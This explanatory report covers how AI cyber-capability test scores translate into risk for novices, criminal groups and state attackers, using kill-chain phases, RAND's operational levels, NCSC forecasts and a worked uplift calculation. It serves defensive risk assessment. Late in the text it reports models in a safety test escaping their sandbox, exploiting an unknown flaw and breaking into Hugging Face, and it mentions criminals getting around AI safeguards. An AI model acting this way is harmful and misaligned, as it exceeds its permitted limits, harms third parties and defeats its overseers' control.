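# Judging AI cyber risk by attacker: how the same capability scores combine with what novices, criminal groups and states already have

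## Why can the same AI test scores mean different risk for different attackers?

AI companies and government institutes test how well AI systems can help with attacks on computer networks or carry them out. Most tests cover only one part of an attack, such as finding a flaw in a program or moving through a network undetected. The risk these results imply depends on who would be using the system.

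The same AI test scores can mean different risk because attackers differ in what they already have. Suppose an AI system is good at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) but poor at avoiding detection. A group that already knows how to stay hidden in a network and lacks only exploits can use the system to complete attacks it couldn't before. A novice who gets the same exploit breaks in, but sets off an alarm and loses access before reaching anything of value.

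### The phases of an intrusion

Security analysts describe an intrusion as a series of phases. The best-known scheme is the Cyber Kill Chain. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it from American military targeting doctrine. The chain has seven phases. The attacker researches and picks targets (reconnaissance), packs an exploit and a remote-control program into a file (weaponization), sends the file (delivery), sets off the code on the victim's machine (exploitation), plants a backdoor (installation) and opens a channel to an outside server (command and control). Only then can the attacker pursue the intrusion's goal, usually stealing data (actions on objectives).

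An intrusion is a chain of phases, so a deficiency in any one of them interrupts the whole attack. Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders, who need to stop an intruder only once, but the same fact explains why novices struggle. In their example, an intruder has a zero-day, an exploit for a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed, but reuses tools or servers that the defenders have learned to recognise. The zero-day is a major improvement, but it is "fruitless". In a sample campaign of three attempts over seven months, the defenders had no protection against the zero-day when it first appeared. In the second attempt, the attacker reused it with new packaging and new delivery servers, and got past the earlier defences. All three attempts still failed because each time the defenders had a countermeasure at some other phase.

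The other common vocabulary is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts behaviour by tactic, which MITRE describes as the attacker's reason for an action. There are now 15 tactics for company networks: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Many descriptions give 14, as MITRE's poster *Enterprise Framework* (2023) does, but MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics in April 2026, according to that month's edition of its *Updates* (2026). Each tactic covers particular methods, and the October edition of *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

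Six phases matter most for what follows:

- **Reconnaissance** is gathering information with which to plan the attack.
- **Initial access** is getting into the network at all.
- **Exploit development** is turning a software flaw into code that reliably takes advantage of it. ATT&CK has no tactic of this name; the nearest is resource development, the preparation of whatever an operation will need.
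- **Lateral movement** is going from the first machine to others in the same network.
- **Evasion** is staying unnoticed, either by looking like normal activity (ATT&CK's stealth) or by breaking the defenders' security tools (its defense impairment).
- **Exfiltration** is getting stolen data out.

The phases of a real intrusion can overlap, and some attacks skip one. Evasion is part of most of the other phases. Hutchins and colleagues point out that an intruder can exploit users instead of a software flaw. Someone who tricks an employee into handing over a password may not need a software exploit. A weakness in one phase therefore limits an attacker only if their planned attack includes that phase.

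### From test results to a profile

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the main ways evaluators test an AI system on these phases. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the system has to solve a security puzzle in an isolated environment, often by finding a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated network, where the system has to carry out many steps in sequence. When evaluators group the results by phase, they get a phase-score profile, which lists one score for each phase.

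Google DeepMind published such a profile early on. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested the model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs. The challenges were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. It could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The table shows its scores by skill, beside those of an imaginary system with the same scores except that the highest and lowest are swapped.

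| Skill | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Imaginary mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding discovery and attribution) | 40% | 6% |
| Malware development | 30% | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11% | 11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6% | 40% |
| Plain average of the four | 22% | 22% |

Both systems average 22%, but that figure doesn't show which attackers each would help. Gemini's profile suits an attacker who has working exploits but keeps getting caught. The system from the opening example would be most useful to a group that hides well but lacks exploits.

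Another weakness of a total score is that it depends on the mix of challenges in the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 22% of this set, but it would have solved about 6% of a set with only exploitation challenges and about 40% of one with only operational security challenges.

The scores describe an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Rodriguez and colleagues judged unable to give attackers any breakthrough. They also suggest that the model may have done better at operational security because those challenges depend less on long runs of flawless syntax. If so, part of the gap between 40% and 6% reflects the format of the tasks, and the four scores are not on the same scale.

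Evasion is also hard to test realistically. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI agents in cyber ranges work without defenders who could notice them. For the novice in the opening example, the outcome depends on whether anyone notices the attack, so the risk judgement relies most on the evasion score, which may have the least evidence behind it.

Newer evaluations still test skills separately, but they also test complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from a company that tests AI systems for security risks, sets separate challenges in network attack, in vulnerability research and exploitation, and in evasion. It then uses a benchmark of multi-stage operations to test whether the model can carry out an attack from end to end. The two kinds of test measure different abilities, since a system can pass every isolated task and still fail to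 combine those skills in one attack.

### What the attacker already has

Judging risk requires describing the attacker in the same way that a profile describes the AI system. An attacker's *baseline* is what they can achieve in each phase without the AI system under assessment, using people, existing tools (including older AI systems) and bought services. A *gap* is a phase in which the baseline is too weak for the intended attack. *Uplift* is the change in what the attacker can achieve once they also have the AI system. Analysts state it as a ratio or a difference.

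Uplift can make an attack more likely to succeed (efficacy uplift) or lead to more attempted attacks (volume uplift). Rodriguez and colleagues draw a similar line between "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. They thought the AI of early 2025 mostly gave throughput uplift.

The last term is *bottleneck*, the phase that most limits a given attacker's chance of completing the attack. AI help with that phase raises the chance a lot, until another phase becomes the bottleneck. Help with other phases raises it much less, even if the AI scores well on tests of them, which is why the novice with an excellent exploit still can't complete the attack.

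The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers assess bottlenecks directly by asking whether a system can do certain difficult things, such as finding a zero-day or writing complex malware, "significantly better than other available baseline resources". That is the right comparison, but it doesn't specify whose resources to use as the baseline.

The choice of attacker makes a large difference, as a survey by Rodriguez and colleagues incidentally shows. They asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the resources needed to repeat thirteen well-known attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. To keep the estimates comparable, every expert had to imagine the same attacker, a security specialist of median skill at Google working without AI. The researchers called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources. Weaponization was a bottleneck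 in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%.

These numbers apply to that specialist. A criminal group that buys ready-made malware would spend far less time on weaponization, and a beginner might never manage it, so there is little reason to apply the specialist's ranking to either. The bottlenecks also depend on the type of attack. In large data breaches, the experts found them spread more evenly across the phases.

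Three reference attackers are enough to show the range:

- **A novice** has little or no training in security and works alone, with free tools and not much money.
- **An organised criminal group** has some specialists, an income from earlier crimes, and suppliers from whom it can buy what its members cannot make. It wants money and usually does not mind much which victim pays.
- **A state operator** works for an intelligence service or an armed force, with a salaried team and time to spare. Hutchins and colleagues had this kind of adversary in mind when they described well-resourced and trained intruders whose campaigns last for years and who seek economic, proprietary or national security information.

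RAND, an American research institute, divides the same range more finely into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5.

The system from the opening example would help each attacker differently. The novice gains an exploit but still can't evade detection. The criminal group may gain a great deal if it already hides well and has been relying on old, widely patched flaws. A state operator with its own exploit developers can probably already do what the system does, so it would mainly save time.

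### Capability and risk

*Capability* is what an AI system can do, and a test can measure it without considering who might use the system. *Risk* is the harm to expect from somebody having the system, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* describes a threat as people with intent, opportunity and capability. An AI system mostly adds to the attacker's capability, and only in some phases of an attack.

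Companies mostly measure capability, although they would rather measure risk. The Frontier Model Forum compared the thresholds at which its members promise extra assessment or safeguards. It found that thresholds defined by level of risk are hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Thresholds defined by capability are the most common.

AI companies' cyber risk thresholds often specify an attacker. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold referred to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. Microsoft's "high" level concerned people of low to medium skill, while its "critical" level also covered well-resourced experts attacking hardened targets. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds specified no attacker. Two companies could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a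 system had crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum observes that most of these policies focus on low-skilled attackers and generally have no threshold for highly skilled ones, who may be able to do the most harm.

Comparing a novice with a state requires distinguishing total risk from marginal risk. *Total risk* is all the harm expected from an attacker. *Marginal risk* is the part that the AI system adds beyond what the attacker could have done with everything else available. A state operator can pose a very large total risk to which a new AI system adds little, while a novice may pose a small total risk that comes mostly from the system.

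A company deciding whether to release a system should look mainly at the marginal risk, because withholding the system would not prevent attacks that people can mount without it. People defending a hospital or a power grid have to deal with the total risk.

The baseline for marginal risk, though, includes whatever AI systems attackers can already use, so it rises with every release. If each new system is only a little more dangerous than the one before, every release can look acceptable while the total risk grows a lot. An assessor can guard against this by measuring against both the current baseline and a fixed one from an earlier date.

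## What does each kind of attacker lack before AI is added?

Several organisations have published descriptions of attackers. None simply lists what each kind lacks, but together they give a fairly clear picture of what a novice, a criminal group and a state each lack before AI is added. RAND's levels describe the people, time and money behind an attack. The British government forecast how much AI would help each kind of attacker in each phase, which depends on the AI as well as on what the attacker lacks. Other schemes sort attackers by skill or by the resources they start with.

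### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, defines the levels OC1 to OC5. The report is about preventing the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. Companies need to decide which attackers to protect their weights from, so the researchers consulted experts to draw up a scale of attacks. They interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level covers operations up to roughly what a certain team could carry out.

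| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget (up to) | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure |
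| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Infrastructure here means things like the servers and tools an attacker uses. OC3 also covers insiders, such as disgruntled employees, who have much less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems.

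RAND's levels describe operations rather than attackers. Each level's title is only an example, and the definition takes precedence over it. An experienced hacker who attacks thousands of random targets at once is running an OC1 operation, and a capable group that attacks a low-priority victim is running an OC2 operation. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations anywhere reach OC5. It therefore makes little sense to assign a group a level without knowing how much effort it will put into a particular target.

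Risk modellers often use the levels to label attackers anyway. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assigns OC1 to a lone amateur who defrauds businesses by email. In one of its models, the attacker is a ransomware group, which locks victims' files and demands payment. The group is at about OC3, with around ten people and $1 million. It seeks an average ransom of about $100,000, so it would soon go broke if it spent $1 million on each victim. The $1 million must therefore be the group's budget for many attacks, and a typical attack would cost far less than the OC3 ceiling.

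RAND's single scale also assumes that skill, staff and money rise together. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI developers' safety policies. One, from the developer Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. That student has an OC3 budget but can't do the work of ten experienced professionals. Zhang would instead rate attackers separately on technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These ratings can affect how evaluators run a test, such as whether they give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred, which depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

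Neither scheme lists the phases of an intrusion that an attacker can manage. RAND came closer by rating 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, at each level. The scores, from 1 to 5, are rough likelihoods that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic defences. Eight methods were probably infeasible up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5.

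Other methods are open to almost anyone. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of AI companies' research ideas, repeated the exercise with experts. They thought several methods were feasible even at OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). These methods succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes, so what an attacker lacks depends partly on the victim.

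RAND also matched each level with a set of defences that "can likely thwart" such attacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND gives a number for the attacker's budget but not for "likely". A risk model can take the attacker's resources from RAND's definitions but needs another source for the probability of success.

### The NCSC's forecasts

In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), forecast how much AI would help three classes of attacker over the following two years, at each phase of an attack.

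| Phase | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists | Organised crime groups, capable states and companies selling to states | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
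| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On the NCSC's scale, "uplift" without an adjective is more than "moderate uplift" and less than "significant uplift".

Less-skilled attackers were expected to gain most in social engineering because AI could write convincing messages without the mistakes that often give phishing away. This gain was "from low base", meaning that a novice can improve more than anyone else and still be worse at social engineering than a professional.

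In the forecasts for tools, organised criminals gain less from AI than novices or highly capable states do. They already have working malware, so an AI that writes ordinary code offers them little, while a novice starts with almost nothing. Highly capable states might gain more because of the malware they hold. The NCSC thought that AI could produce malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good exploit data, and that these states possibly had large enough collections of malware to train it.

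An assessor can't tell from a forecast of low uplift alone whether an attacker needs no help in a phase or AI can't provide it. Novices are weak at lateral movement, yet the NCSC expected AI to give them no help with it. It thought the work would continue to depend on human expertise, so any small benefit would go to people who were already capable. The forecast uplift for states in the same phase is nearly as low, but they already have people who can do the work.

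AI gives every kind of attacker the same uplift in exfiltration, because it helps mostly by summarising large amounts of data quickly. This makes it easier to find the files worth stealing.

These were forecasts for the period to 2025. The NCSC assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and warned that one could change the outlook for malware and zero-days. It gave no separate forecast for evasion.

The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025 and had no such table. The earlier assessment had emphasised social engineering, but the NCSC now thought the most significant development would be AI help with finding and exploiting software flaws. It was almost certain that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, and thought it highly likely that they would help skilled attackers find zero-days. This replaced the forecast,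 made less than 16 months earlier, of minimal uplift in tools for organised criminals.

The NCSC still thought that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It also still expected novices to improve from a low base, but now added that skilled criminals would help them by getting around the safeguards on AI models and selling the resulting tools as a service. It considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and thought that skilled people would have to stay involved.

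The latest update is the NCSC's annual review of November 2026. According to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, the NCSC expects that by 2028 AI-powered malware will probably play a part in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. Another techUK summary, *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, reports that the NCSC saw no real attacks in which AI made a new class of attack possible. That fits the NCSC's 2024 forecast that AI would improve existing techniques, but it doesn't show whether the separate forecasts for each phase were right.

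### Skill, scale and starting resources

A novice may be unable to carry out an attack at all, while a state may be able to, but not as often as it would like. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page matrix, separates these problems by listing what each class of attacker could do with more expertise and what it could do if it operated at a larger scale.

| Attacker | Expertise upgrade | Scale upgrade |
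|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Causing harm once given access | Learning that a cyberattack is an option |
| Technical person, not a security expert | Running an attack from start to finish | Learning that a cyberattack is an option |
| Specialist, such as a crime organisation | Attacking hardened targets | Tailored phishing and other cybercrime at scale |
| Cybersecurity expert | Running a long-term covert operation | Finding and prioritising targets |
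| State | Genuinely new methods of attack | Running many more long-term covert operations |

The expertise column summarises each attacker's main gap. Someone with general technical skills can carry out parts of an attack but can't complete it. A crime organisation can complete attacks on ordinary victims but not on well-defended ones. The only expertise a state lacks is methods that nobody has used before, so most of what AI could offer it is in the scale column. The expertise and scale columns correspond closely to efficacy uplift and volume uplift.

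A third column lists tools that AI could help each class create for others to use. For most classes, Irregular's entry is an automated attack tool. One attacker's skill can therefore fill another's gap, which is easy to miss in a chart that shows the classes separately.

The matrix comes without numbers or supporting evidence. It fits well with RAND's levels but isn't independent of them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a web page about RAND's report, says that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report.

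Attackers start with other resources besides skill. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes attackers as climbing a ladder towards a gate. The rungs are resources such as expertise, money, infrastructure, staff and access, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker. Few attackers start at the bottom. AI adds some of the missing rungs, but an attacker who still lacks others can't reach the gate.

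The ladder is useful because it includes things that an AI system can't supply through intelligence alone. Musheno recommends that tests compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

But in an intrusion, a very good exploit doesn't make up for being unable to hide. The ladder comparison is misleading in this respect, because it suggests that enough progress of any kind brings the attacker closer. The CSIS commentary helps assessors frame the question, but it doesn't count how many rungs each attacker has, so they have to work that out themselves.

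### The gaps of a novice, a criminal group and a state

The table is based on these sources and on what each phase requires. It assumes the target is a reasonably well-run organisation. The evasion entries have the weakest support because they rest mostly on inference.

| Phase | Novice | Organised criminal group | State operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | A gap if the target is specific, but random attacks need little of it | Able, but short of time to study each victim | Able, but short of time |
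| Initial access | A gap, unless the victim has left an easy way in | Little or no gap, since it can use phishing or buy access | Rarely a gap |
| Exploit development | A large gap | Can buy exploits for common flaws, but lacks good zero-days | Rarely a gap |
| Lateral movement | A large gap | Depends on the members' own skill | Rarely a gap |
| Evasion | A large gap | A partial gap, because defenders learn to recognise tools sold to many buyers | Rarely a gap, except against the best-defended targets |
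| Exfiltration | Seldom gets this far | Able, but sorting the stolen data takes time | Able, but may collect more than analysts can read |

**The novice.** A novice's hardest problems begin after getting in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts thought that even OC1 operations could exploit exposed passwords and careless employees, so a novice who tries enough victims will probably get into some of them. Recent incidents make this more plausible. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, a news report on the NCSC's 2026 review, lists four familiar ways in that accounted for 88% of incidents in large organisations: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and flaws in remote services. Not all of these are easy, but a novice can manage phishing or log in with a stolen password.

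Once inside, the novice has to understand an unfamiliar network, move through it and avoid setting off alarms. The NCSC expected AI to give less-skilled attackers no help with lateral movement before 2026, and an OC1 operation has no infrastructure of its own. Most of this is irrelevant to a novice who only wants to take over one email account, but the gaps become decisive when the aim is to steal something valuable from deep inside a company.

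**The criminal group.** A criminal group can buy a lot of what it lacks. Brokers sell access to networks that somebody has already broken into. Ransomware developers rent out their malware, often for a share of the ransom, and other suppliers offer hosting that ignores complaints from the police. The ransomware group in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for example, is an affiliate that uses another group's ransomware and has only some ability to build or adapt tools.

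A criminal group's baseline includes what it can get from these markets. If a group can already rent good malware, an AI system that writes malware of the same quality gives it little new ability. The system might save the group money or let it stop sharing its ransoms, and the group could then attack more victims. An assessor who looked only at the members' programming skills would see a large gap and overestimate how much the AI system helps.

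Criminal groups can't buy everything they need, however. A group can buy access to a victim's systems, but someone still has to work out where that victim keeps its backups and valuable files. Defenders also have more chances to recognise products that many criminals use. A criminal group's own skill therefore matters most after entry and against hardened targets. This agrees with Irregular's matrix, in which more expertise would let a crime organisation attack hardened targets.

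Novices can buy from the same markets. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to "anyone willing to pay". A novice with money can fill some gaps this way without learning anything or using an advanced AI model directly. RAND's $1,000 ceiling for OC1 considerably limits such purchases, but the undergraduate described in Magic's policy has $1 million and could buy much more. Any description of a novice therefore needs to include a budget.

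**The state operator.** A highly capable state can carry out every phase of an attack, but it lacks enough skilled people to do so against every target it might care about. RAND's definitions imply this, though RAND doesn't say so directly. An OC4 operation can take up to 100 people for a year, so 100 operations of that size would take 10,000 people for a year. An OC5 operation takes up to 1,000 people for several years, and RAND notes that even the most advanced states seldom mount one. It also cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. That figure is old, but it is far smaller than the number of organisations a large intelligence service might want to watch.

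Money limits states less than the price of individual tools suggests. In RAND's example, an exploit for the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit, and the teams and servers to use it, pays much less for each further operation. An AI system that reads stolen documents or investigates possible targets could free up analysts, so it might be worth more to such a state than one that writes exploits.

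States don't always use their most advanced exploits. According to techUK, the state-linked intrusions in the NCSC's 2026 review often exploited flaws for which a fix was already available. If one of these flaws is enough to get in, exploit development isn't the bottleneck in that operation.

States also differ a lot. The NCSC's 2024 table groups "capable" states with organised criminals and puts only "highly capable" states in a separate class. Even a major cyber power can lack something the top class is supposed to have. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian cyber operators have been retraining open-source AI models instead of developing their own from scratch.

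### How well do assessors know these baselines?

Most of the evidence is expert judgement. RAND explains how it collected its experts' views, but the scores are what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not exact averages. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the estimates are least certain for the attackers who could do the most damage. The NCSC can draw on classified intelligence, which may make its judgements better but prevents outsiders from checking them.

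Records of real attacks are more concrete but incomplete. The NCSC gave support in 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, which provide some evidence about the attackers who were detected. RAND warns that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. An estimate based only on detected attacks will therefore understate how capable and active the best attackers are.

Experiments can directly measure what people with a given level of skill can do without AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which half of the 157 participants attempted security challenges without AI tools. To represent a criminal group, a control group like this would also need the tools and services that the criminals could buy.

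Differences within a class may matter as much as differences between classes. RAND's OC3 includes ransomware groups, well-resourced terrorists and a single angry employee. The employee already has access and doesn't need to break in, but may not know how to write an exploit. RAND groups them because defending against each takes a similar investment. That grouping is useful to defenders but not for estimating uplift, because the same AI system would help the employee and the ransomware group in different phases of an attack.

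RAND's feasibility scores cause a related problem because each one represents the most capable attacker in the class. Defenders are right to plan for that attacker, but using the scores as a baseline would hide what the others in the class lack and make AI look less helpful to them than it is. An assessor estimating uplift needs a baseline for the typical attacker as well as the most capable one, and preferably for a range of attackers.

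Baselines also go out of date, partly because attackers already use AI. The NCSC said in January 2024 that every type of attacker was doing so to some degree. An attacker without AI is still a useful control in an experiment, but is now a poor description of a working criminal. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya advises companies that classifying attackers by past signs of skill may no longer be reliable, because less capable people may now be working above their expected level.

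The NCSC's forecasts show how fast this happens. In May 2025, it judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. According to the CSIS commentary, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw, gained higher privileges and moved from system to system. The incident involved several phases of an attack for which the NCSC had expected attackers to need skilled people, although it was a failed safety test and not a criminal's attack.

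RAND's definitions can still apply after such changes. An operation counts as OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months, whether or not ten people took part. If one person with an AI agent could do the same work, that person would be running an OC3 operation, perhaps with an OC1 budget. A defender could still use the level to judge how strong the attack is, but an assessor could no longer infer from it what skills, staff or money the attacker had.

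## How is uplift computed against an attacker's own baseline?

An assessor computes uplift by estimating an attacker's chance of completing an intrusion with and without the AI system, then comparing the two. The estimate without AI is based on the attacker's baseline ability in each phase of the intrusion. The estimate with AI also uses the system's score in each phase and an assumption about how the two abilities combine.

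### The calculation

For a given phase of the intended attack, the attacker has a baseline chance *b* of getting through, and the AI system has a chance *q*. A *combination rule* is the assumption that turns *b* and *q* into *c*, the attacker's chance of getting through the phase with the system. The simplest rule sets *c* to the larger of *b* and *q*. If a novice has a 5% chance of producing a working exploit and the AI has a 50% chance, the novice with the AI has a 50% chance.

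An attacker has to get through every required phase, so the assessor multiplies the chances together. For an attack with *n* phases:

Chance without AI = b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

Chance with AI = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Dividing the chance with AI by the chance without it gives efficacy uplift as a ratio, and subtracting gives it as a difference.

The product should include only phases that the attack requires. When a phase can be completed in several ways, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate its chance of success by subtracting the chance that every option fails from 1. For example, if an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and an independent 20% chance through a software flaw, trying both gives a 44% chance of getting in (1 − 0.7 × 0.8).

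Evasion is hard to treat as a separate factor because it is part of most other phases. If the estimated chance of moving through a network already accounts for getting caught, a separate evasion factor counts that failure twice. For this reason, some of the models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* leave evasion out or set its chance of success to 100%. An assessor who wants a separate evasion factor has to define each of the other factors as the chance of success if the attacker isn't detected.

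### Why each chance depends on earlier phases

Each factor has to be the probability that the attacker gets through a phase *given that they have got through all the earlier ones*. By the chain rule, the product then equals the probability of getting through every phase. Multiplying unconditional probabilities gives the right answer only if the phases are independent, and they usually aren't.

Attackers who succeed in one phase are more likely to succeed in the next, mainly because attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of a class of attackers are veterans with a 90% chance of success in each phase, and half are beginners with a 30% chance. The average in any one phase is 60%, and multiplying that average across five phases gives about 8%. But veterans complete 59% of their attacks and beginners almost none, so the true figure for the class is about 30%. Because mostly veterans reach the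 later phases, the chance of success among attackers who reach a phase rises from 60% in the first to 75% in the second and 84% in the third.

Differences between targets have the same effect. A company that neglects its software updates probably also neglects its monitoring, so an attacker who gets in easily is likely to find the rest of the attack easier too.

Dependence between phases can also make an attack less likely to succeed than the simple product of their probabilities suggests. A clumsy entry may alert the defenders and make every later phase harder, but a model that records each phase only as a success or a failure treats a noisy entry the same as a quiet one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges this limitation in its own models.

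Murray and colleagues suggest modelling a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as an explicit variable that affects several phases. In the example of veterans and beginners, that means computing each group's chance separately and then averaging. Narrower attacker profiles also help because they leave less hidden variation in skill.

An AI system's score on one stage of an attack also needs to be conditional on the system having completed the earlier stages itself. A test of lateral movement may start the system on a machine that somebody else has cleanly broken into, whereas in a real attack its own earlier mistakes could affect this stage. Tests of whole attacks provide a check on the scores for single stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected results from a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude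 Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got through 16 steps on average but completed the attack in none of its ten attempts. A system can therefore get through half the steps on average and still have a close to zero chance of finishing. Two models from April 2026 did finish some attempts, with GPT-5.5 completing two of ten and Claude Mythos Preview six of ten.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe a single attack to steal data or extort money from a company with ordinary defences. Each entry is the probability that a phase succeeds, given that the earlier phases succeeded.

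| Phase | AI system | Novice | Criminal group | State operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and delivery | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Exploit development | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Movement inside the network | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Evasion | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Theft or extortion | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Without AI, the novice's chance of completing the attack is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000. The criminal group's chance is 0.087 and the state's is 0.658.

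Now give each of them the AI system and take the better of the two chances in every phase.

| Attacker | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.000045 | 0.0162 | 360 | 0.016 |
| Criminal group | 0.087 | 0.146 | 1.7 | 0.058 |
| State operator | 0.658 | 0.658 | 1 | 0 |

The AI is better than the novice in every phase, so the novice's new chance of success is the product of the AI's five scores. The criminal group improves only in exploit development, where its chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The state is better than the AI in every phase, so it gains nothing.

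The novice's ratio of 360 is the product of the gains in each phase: 1.5 for reconnaissance and delivery, 10 for exploit development, 6 for movement, 2 for evasion and 2 for theft or extortion. The AI scores highest on reconnaissance and delivery, at 0.9, but the gain there is the smallest because the novice was already fairly good at that phase. The AI scores only 0.3 on movement but makes the novice six times as likely to succeed at it.

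Because the gains from each phase multiply, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides the uplift among phases using logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Exploit development accounts for 39% of the novice's uplift and movement for 30%, while all of the group's uplift comes from exploit development.

### Ratio or difference?

Uplift is by far the largest for the novice when measured as a ratio, but largest for the criminal group when measured as a difference. In 1,000 attempts, the AI would give novices about 16 more successes and criminal groups about 58 more.

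*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines efficacy uplift as a ratio, which has the advantage of showing how much an attacker's situation has changed. After a 360-fold increase, an attack that practically never worked works about once in 62 attempts, which may persuade people who wouldn't have bothered before to try it.

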